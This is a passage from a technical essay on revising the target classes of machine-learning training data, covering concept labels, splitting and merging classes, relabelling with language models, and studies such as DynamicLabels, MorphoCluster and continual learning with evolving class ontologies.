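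Felix and colleagues criticise structured labelling for its limited transparency. A person who only files examples can't easily tell what a model has learned from them, whereas anyone can read a list of terms. They also argue that editing terms is easier than moving sets of documents between labels. That depends on how the documents are stored, since moving a named group is also a single action. A stronger advantage is that a rule applies to documents nobody has opened. Hand-made groups cover only the examples people have filed, and extending them to the rest of a collection requires a trained classifier.

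But a rule can sort emails only by the listed terms, so it can miss one that describes an inheritance without using any of them. A person filing the email by hand would still recognise the topic.

### Feedback on the classes themselves

All these methods assume that somebody can propose a sensible set of classes. In *DynamicLabels*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who had built sets of classes from scratch for machine learning. All eight called this one of the hardest parts of preparing training data, and they revised their classes several times even when they could consult domain experts or existing classifications.

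DynamicLabels collects feedback from crowd workers before a team labels its full dataset. Workers first look at a sample of the data and create their own classes, then label the same sample with the team's classes. The program calculates coverage, the number of items that fit the team's classes, and conflict, the number of items for which workers chose different classes.

In an illustration with 200 photographs, the first set of classes is "forest", "building", "mountain", "sea" and "street". It covers all 200, but workers disagree on 50. The most common conflict, over 30 photographs, is between "building" and "street", and several workers suggest "city" or "urban" instead. The team can compare different sets. One covers 190 photographs with 20 conflicts, and another covers all 200 with 25.

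Neither number is enough to choose by. Merging two classes always removes the conflicts between them, so a team that only wanted to reduce conflict would merge every class into one. The 30 disputed pictures may show buildings on streets. If so, the team has to decide whether its model needs to distinguish buildings from streets. If it does, grouping those pictures separately would keep both options open.

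Over two days, sixteen machine-learning practitioners used DynamicLabels and an ordinary crowd-labelling system on event fliers and photographs of natural scenes. With DynamicLabels, they understood the feedback better, explored more alternatives and noticed conflicts and unusual cases that they might otherwise have missed. These benefits to people choosing classes don't establish that models trained on the resulting labels are more accurate. Park, Ko and colleagues designed DynamicLabels for tasks with many classes, and point out that Revolt had been studied only on yes-or-no questions.

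### Relabelling everything with a language model

Whenever a team changes a definition, a language model can now relabel the whole collection while taking little of the team's time. For text, this removes part of the original reason for grouping examples.

A team that revises its class definitions would want a model's labels and stated reasons to reflect the changes. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tested this by giving three models, Gemma, Qwen and Sonnet, different definitions of the same class and asking whether each text belonged to it. In four examples, all three models included a text under one definition and excluded it under another, and each model's stated reason for excluding it cited the clause that differed.

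The models were less reliable when one definition was a stricter version of another. The Global Terrorism Database's definition of assassination includes failed attempts, while a stricter version requires that the target be killed. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the original. But of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition, it included only 90.4 to 95.5 per cent under the original, depending on the model. For the remaining 4.5 to 9.6 per cent, at least one of the model's two labels was wrong.

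Groups make this kind of inconsistency impossible. Suppose the model files each text once, under "target killed", "target survived" or "no assassination attempt". The original definition assigns the first two groups to the class, and the stricter one assigns only the first:

| Group | Original definition | Successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Target killed | Include | Include |
| Target survived | Include | Exclude |
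| No assassination attempt | Exclude | Exclude |

Every text in the stricter class is also in the broader one, because both labels depend on the same group. The model may put a text in the wrong group, but a person who corrects the group corrects both labels.

The groups have to capture the property that the new definition uses. Another definition in the same study, for example, requires 50 or more people. A team that had sorted its texts into "large crowd" and "small crowd" would have to reread them to apply that limit. Recording the number of people instead would let the team apply any limit without rereading.

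## Changing the target classes

Once a team has sorted its examples and recorded their concepts, it can revise its target classes without starting again, but how much earlier work it can reuse depends on the revision. Renaming a class takes almost no work. Splitting a class may require the team to re-examine all of its examples or none of them, depending on what the team recorded the first time.

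### How old and new classes relate

Biologists have this problem whenever they reclassify species, because a name can stay in use for decades while the set of animals it covers changes. Franz, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change*, compared six classifications of a group of weevils published between 1936 and 2013. They described how a class in one classification relates to a class in another using five possible relations. Specialists stated 75 such relations among 54 classes, and a logic program worked out the others and flagged contradictions. Applied to training data, the five relations show how far an old class label can be trusted after a revision:

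| Relation | Typical revision | What the old class label settles |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new class have the same members | Rename | The new label |
| New class contains the old one | Merge, or a looser definition | The new label |
| Old class contains the new one | Split, or a stricter definition | Only that the example is a candidate |
| The classes partly overlap | A boundary that moves both ways | Nothing for certain |
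| The classes share no members | A wholly new class | That the example isn't in the new class |

Renaming or merging classes doesn't require concept labels, because the old class labels are enough. A clinic can merge "mole" and "seborrhoeic keratosis" into "benign" with one command, but it should keep the original labels in case it needs to undo the merge.

Some revisions change what a class covers but keep its name. In an example from *CLEO* (Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024), a model first learns the classes "animal" and "vehicle". Birds and frogs later get their own classes, so "animal" now covers only cats and dogs. An old picture of a frog still has the label "animal", which is a valid class name but is now wrong for that picture. Storing the version of the class definition with each label makes such errors easy to find.

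### Splitting a class

Concept labels are most useful when a class splits or its boundary moves, since the old class labels can't determine the new ones. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs of benign moles and wants to divide them into "ordinary" and "atypical". If a dermatologist defines an atypical mole as one with an irregular edge and several colours, and the clinic has recorded both concepts for each photograph, a program can relabel all 1,000.

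More often, the recorded concepts capture only part of her general impression. Of 1,000 moles, perhaps 700 have none of the signs she associates with atypical moles, 60 have three or more, and 240 have one or two. She can check 20 from each of the first two groups, label the rest of those groups in bulk, and look at the 240 individually. That takes 280 decisions instead of 1,000. But if the distinction depends on something nobody recorded, such as whether the mole has changed since last year, the concept labels don't help.

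Software can suggest a first division when the stored concepts don't provide one. *VisTaxa* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that three people used to sort 400 historical charts and maps into a hierarchy of 51 categories. The tool's "divide" command uses CLIP to convert each image in a class into 512 numbers, then groups the *n* images into √*n* clusters, rounded down. It would split the 240 uncertain moles into 15 clusters. Each cluster becomes a provisional class that the user can rename, merge or correct, and a "flatten" command undoes the division.

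The clusters reflect what CLIP responds to, which may be the camera or the patient's skin tone rather than anything diagnostic. A poor division does little harm if the dermatologist notices it, because it's easy to undo. When several experts revise the classes together, Zhang and colleagues recommend that they agree on the hierarchy before they discuss individual images. People working from different hierarchies will disagree systematically about labels, so settling the labels first would waste their time.

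### Moving a boundary from two signs to three

Suppose the clinic refers a lesion urgently if it has at least two of ten listed signs, and later raises the threshold to three. All 1,000 patients on file had a biopsy.

| Signs recorded | Lesions | Melanomas on biopsy | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 700 | 20 | Routine | Routine |
| 2 | 180 | 50 | Urgent | Routine |
| 3 or more | 120 | 90 | Urgent | Urgent |

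The clinic can work out every new class label from the stored concept labels, without anyone looking at a photograph. Only the 180 lesions with exactly two signs change class. If the clinic had kept only the class labels, it would know that the 700 routine cases were still routine, but someone would have to review all 300 urgent ones.

Gaps in the concept labels matter most near the threshold. A lesion with two signs present and a third marked "cannot tell" could belong to either class, so a person has to decide. Errors matter there too. If a labeller wrongly marks each absent sign as present 3 per cent of the time, a lesion with two real signs and eight absent ones has a 22 per cent chance of gaining at least one false sign. That would keep it in the urgent class unless the labeller had also missed a real sign.

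This works because the clinic's rule defines "urgent", so labels that follow a new rule are correct by definition. But melanoma is a matter of fact, and a lesion with two signs and a positive biopsy is a melanoma under either rule. If the clinic used the count of signs to diagnose melanoma, as the first Heidelberg system did, raising the threshold would change the predictions but not the labels. The rule would flag 90 of the 160 melanomas instead of 140, while the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas would rise from 47 to 75 per cent. If the clinic relabelled its training data by the new rule, it would train its model on 50 confirmed melanomas labelled as harmless.

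Many fields have both kinds of class. A company's policy determines whether a payment is "suspicious", but the payment is fraudulent only if the cardholder didn't make it. Definitions of factual classes can also change. If pathologists moved the line between an atypical mole and an early melanoma, someone would have to re-examine the tissue, because concept labels taken from photographs don't record what the microscope showed.

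*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* proves when an old label must still be right after a definition changes, for classes defined by rules. Suppose a clinic's rule is "veil and several colours", and the clinic changes what counts as several colours. A lesion without a veil fails the rule under any new definition, so its label is still right. If the rule is "veil or several colours", every lesion with a veil still passes. A program can apply this reasoning to longer rules and recheck only the records whose labels it can't confirm this way.

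On test data that included financial and cybersecurity records, the method reprocessed 14.7 per cent of the old records, which included 94.6 per cent of those the revision affected. An update took 179 seconds, compared with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining. Saving 14 minutes of computing hardly justifies the added complexity, but reprocessing so few records would matter a great deal if an expert had to recheck each one by hand.

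### Adding a class

A new class may take its members from an old catch-all such as "other", or it may cover cases the team has never seen. The team can use stored concepts to find candidates for it, for example by listing every lesion with an unusual combination of signs, but can't use them to confirm that those lesions belong together.

A new class also tends to bring new concepts, which nobody has labelled in the old examples. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, give the example of "webbed feet", a concept introduced when geese join a collection that already includes ducks. In three image collections, an average of 35.7 per cent of the software's matches for later concepts came from images of earlier classes. A clinic that adds a concept along with a class should therefore label that concept in its old photographs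 too. If it treats the blank entries as "absent", more than a few may be wrong.

### Re-sorting plankton from 65 classes into 280

The largest revision in this literature concerns plankton images. Experts had sorted 584,000 of them, taken by an underwater camera, into 65 classes, and another million had no labels. In *MorphoCluster*, Schröder, Kiko and Koch (2020) trained a network on two-thirds of the labelled images, then sorted the remaining third together with the unlabelled million, without using the old classes.

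The network reduced each image to 32 numbers, and a clustering program picked out the densest groups of similar images. A person approved the groups that looked uniform and rejected the mixed ones. To enlarge an approved group, the program ranked the remaining images by similarity and showed them in pages of 50. The person only had to find the page where the images stopped matching, and the program skipped ahead so that the person didn't have to view most pages. Six rounds, each allowing smaller groups than the last, produced 1,192 groups. The program arranged these in a tree, and the person merged, moved and named its branches, ending with 280 categories under 26 broad headings.

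Sorting 1,179,619 images took the person 70.9 hours, an average of about 16,600 images an hour. The rate fell from about 196,000 an hour in the first round, which was mostly common debris, to only 834 in the last, because the remaining groups were small and rare. About 16,400 images remained ungrouped.

Kiko checked samples from each new category and judged that an average of 94.9 per cent of the images belonged there, compared with 73.8 per cent for the old classes. Kiko had also done the new sorting and much of the old, so the figures show how consistent the categories looked to one expert. Other plankton specialists might divide the images differently.

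The revision regrouped images across the old classes as well as dividing those classes into smaller ones. On average, only 65 per cent of the previously labelled images in a new category came from the same old class. Some of the others had probably been mislabelled, and some old classes had split up groups of similar-looking images. A method that assumed each new category came from a single old class would have misplaced many images.

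The groups should make later revisions faster. Naming and rearranging them took 12.2 of the 70.9 hours, and a biologist who wanted to build different categories from the same groups would have to repeat only that part. For example, some groups contain decaying organisms that are turning into debris. A biologist could assign each of these groups as a whole to animals or to dead matter, depending on the study.

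Schröder and colleagues also tested whether the procedure could reveal classes the network had not been trained on. They left four classes out of training, and each was still the main class in at least one group. The rarest, a marine worm called *Poeobius*, emerged only in the final round. The groups depend on what the network responds to, and the expert named them afterwards, so they are not elicited concepts. Naming was quick because plankton specialists can usually recognise what a page of similar images has in common, which may be harder with skin lesions.

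### Relabel the old data or label new data?

A team that can relabel its old examples might still do better to label new ones instead. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) tested this for classes that are split into finer ones. In its main experiment, a team has 50,000 wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist collection, labelled with 123 broad groups called orders. The team now needs to distinguish 810 species and can obtain 50,000 species labels.

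| Training data | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|
| 50,000 old photographs, relabelled by species | 71.26% |
| 50,000 new photographs, labelled by species | 73.64% |
| The new photographs, plus the old ones with their order labels | 82.98% |
| The same, with the order labels also used to guide guesses about species | 84.34% |
| All 100,000 photographs, labelled by species | 84.51% |

All these models started from one already trained to classify the old photographs by order. Models trained from scratch did about equally well with relabelled and new photographs, at 65.78 and 65.69 per cent. The new photographs therefore helped because the existing model hadn't been trained on them, not because they were better.

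The much larger gain came from continuing to use the old labels. An order label doesn't identify the species, but it rules out most of them. The model can learn from it because the probability of an order is the sum of the probabilities of its species:

P(beetle) = ∑ P(species *s*), over all beetle species *s*

If an old photograph has the label "beetle", training pushes this sum towards 1 without favouring any particular beetle species. The program also uses the label to correct the model's predictions. If the model gives the photograph a probability of 0.5 for a butterfly species and 0.3 and 0.2 for two beetle species, the program sets the butterfly's probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The model then trains on the corrected prediction.

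With these techniques, 50,000 species labels did almost as well as 100,000. Lin and colleagues conclude that teams should always label new data. They call the result for all 100,000 labels an upper bound, but they trained that model without the order labels, so other methods can beat it. In a version with four successive sets of classes, their best method scored 85.3 per cent, compared with 84.6 for the upper bound.

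Results were less clear on Mapillary, a collection of street scenes whose publishers had actually revised the classes, merging some and splitting others. With 9,000 images at each stage, relabelling the old images scored 35.01 on a measure of how well the predicted regions match the true ones. Labelling new images scored 34.08, or 35.72 when the old labels were used as well. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

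Their advice also assumes that relabelling an old image takes as much work as labelling a new one. They defend this by pointing out that the publishers of large datasets usually relabel from scratch, to avoid carrying over old mistakes. Concept groups are meant to make relabelling faster. At five seconds per label, 50,000 labels take about 69 hours. If the old photographs are already in 2,000 groups, and assigning a group to a new class takes 30 seconds, relabelling all of them takes about 17 hours. In the 52 hours saved, the team could label 38,000 new photographs, giving it 88,000 with species labels instead of 50,000. This estimate leaves out the time spent forming the groups, which the team has to spread over all the revisions that use them, and assumes that each group contains only one species.

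Making relabelling easier wouldn't necessarily produce a better model. On iNaturalist, the best method was already within 0.2 points of the result with every photograph relabelled, so there was little left to gain. There was more to gain on a collection of everyday images with only 1,000 at each stage, where combining new labels with the old ones reached 38.5 per cent, compared with 42.3 when all the images had the new labels. Relabelling by group therefore seems most worthwhile when new examples are scarce, as with a rare cancer, or when the new classes don't fit neatly within the old ones. A team may also need correct labels on the old records themselves. For example, a biologist can't use new pictures to count how many animals of each kind were in the water ten years ago.

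### What needs retraining

When the labels change, a concept bottleneck model often needs changes only to its predictor, the part that turns concept scores into a class. If the predictor is a written rule, raising the threshold from two signs to three means editing one number. If it is a set of weights, the clinic can refit them from its table of concept labels in seconds. The encoder stays as it is because the concepts haven't changed.

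An ordinary network offers no such guarantee. Lin and colleagues also kept the network's internal features fixed and retrained only its final layer on the new photographs. Accuracy on species was 50.82 per cent, compared with 73.64 per cent when they retrained the whole network. The network had learned to tell beetles from butterflies, and its features had evidently lost much of what distinguishes one beetle from another. A bottleneck has the same weakness if the new classes depend on a concept outside its vocabulary. The clinic then needs to add the concept, label examples of it and retrain the encoder as well.

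Relabelling by group is impossible if the old examples no longer exist, perhaps because a hospital had to delete them. Muralidhara and colleagues study this problem for models that divide a street scene into regions. Their method uses the old model as a teacher while the new one learns the finer classes. Where the old model labels something "vehicle", the new one may correctly label it "bicycle", and a direct comparison would penalise the correct label. The method therefore adds the new model's probabilities for "vehicle" and "bicycle" before comparing the sum with the old model's probability for "vehicle". If the old model gives 0.9 and the new one gives 0.2 and 0.7, there is no penalty.

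Ji and colleagues address the same problem in a bottleneck that gains classes and concepts over time. Before deleting the images, their program stores averages that allow it to learn concepts nobody has named yet. A vision-language model represents an image as a list of numbers *u* and a phrase as a list *e*, and scores the match as *e* · *u*. To predict that score from a feature *z* of the image, the program needs the average of *z* times the score over all the old images. This can be rearranged:

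average of *z*(*e* · *u*) = *e* · (average of *zu*)

The average on the right doesn't involve the phrase. Suppose two duck pictures have *z* = 1 and 3, and *u* = (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The program stores the average of *zu*, which is (1.4, 1.2), and deletes the pictures. If someone later adds the phrase "webbed feet", with *e* = (0, 1), the stored average gives 1.2, the same value the pictures would have given.

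The program can also use such averages to refit the predictor for the old classes. In nine tests on birds, aircraft and everyday images, this raised accuracy on the old classes by 8 to 18.5 percentage points compared with leaving their weights alone. In the tests with ten batches of classes, letting the old classes use the new concepts added another 7.4 points for birds and 6.6 for aircraft. When bird species arrived in ten batches, the model's accuracy on all the species so far averaged 74.2 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent for *CI-CBM* (2026), the strongest earlier method that stores no old images.

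It's hard to tell from these gains whether the model detects the concepts. Ji and colleagues compared its scores for newly named colours with people's labels, comparing only birds of the same species so that recognising the species couldn't help. The AUC was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The method also handles only added classes. A team could merge two classes by combining their averages but couldn't split one, because an average doesn't record which images went into it.

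### Relabelling from a rewritten definition

The main alternative to stored groups is to relabel everything with a language model. Content moderation has moved towards this approach, as companies often rewrite their rules. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes systems that include the written policy in the model's instructions, so editing the policy changes the decisions without retraining. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps the model and its instructions fixed and instead updates a library of past cases, even when the policy adds a label or moves a boundary.

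Language models can relabel a dataset with new classes at very little cost. In *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026), language-model agents also design the categories. Some agents propose categories from samples of the texts, and another merges the proposals. Others test the result on unseen texts and recommend merging, splitting, renaming, adding or removing categories. A cheaper model then assigns every text to a category using only the written definitions. Labelling about 82,000 texts across seven collections this way cost $22, or roughly 27 cents per thousand texts, which is less than human labellers would charge.

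Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Given the right number of categories, the system matched the human-made classes on 82 to 89 per cent of texts in four collections of requests to banks and voice assistants. It matched them on 59 per cent of forum titles and only 35 per cent of comments labelled by emotion. Some of the mismatches arose because the agents created different categories from the human ones, so a model that received an expert's own definitions might do better.

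Definitions may also need examples. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to label charts and maps automatically. Matching each image to the most similar human-labelled one gave exactly the right labels 39.75 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when using the category names alone. They used a small, old version of CLIP and gave it names without definitions, so a current model would probably narrow the gap. But a team with concept groups already has examples, and can put two or three from each group beside the new definition.

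Models can also learn to apply policies better. Meta AI's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) trained them by rewarding good decisions in three real moderation tasks. This took as little as a hundredth of the data needed for ordinary training on labelled examples. A company that changes its policy might need to relabel only a few hundred examples by hand.

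Relabelling everything can also change labels that have nothing to do with the revision. Suppose a company rewrites one clause, which should affect 1,000 of its 100,000 texts. If the model gives a different answer on a second reading 3 per cent of the time, about 3,000 other labels will change, and most of the changes will be noise. With stored groups, the company can run the model only on the groups that the new clause might affect and leave every other label alone. Someone should also check a sample from the other groups, in case the clause affects more texts than expected.

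Stored groups are hardest to replace when they depend on specialist judgement. If a model doesn't reliably detect irregular streaks, giving it a new definition of "atypical mole" won't help, but a dermatologist's existing labels for streaks can still be used.

### One vocabulary for explaining and relabelling

Explanations need a short list of concepts, while relabelling benefits from finer distinctions. A hierarchical vocabulary can provide both. In the plankton collection, the 26 broad headings would be few enough to use in an explanation, and the 1,192 groups beneath them could be used for relabelling.

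Of the systems described here, Ji and colleagues' comes closest to using one vocabulary both to explain a model and to relabel its data. Its concepts explain individual decisions. For one photograph of a prothonotary warbler, for example, "yellow crown" raised the score for the correct species by 0.63 and lowered the score for the hooded warbler by 1.19. The concept first appeared in the fourth batch, and the system could then also use it to recognise species from earlier batches. But GPT-5 supplied many of the concepts, software scored them, and the study only added classes. No expert changed what an existing class meant, so the study didn't test relabelling.

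A direct test would start with concepts elicited from experts and measure whether those concepts help people understand the model's decisions. The researchers would then change a class, relabel the old examples by group, and compare the resulting model with one for which experts spent the same number of hours on new labels. They would also need to ask the experts to label some old examples again, to check whether the concepts had kept their meaning.

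Feedzai's fraud taxonomy would be a natural candidate for relabeling, since its concepts are already attached to millions of payments. If the company changed its definition of a suspicious payment, a program could use those concepts to relabel all the payments at once. But the concept labels poorly matched what the experts saw, and their errors would carry over to the new labels.
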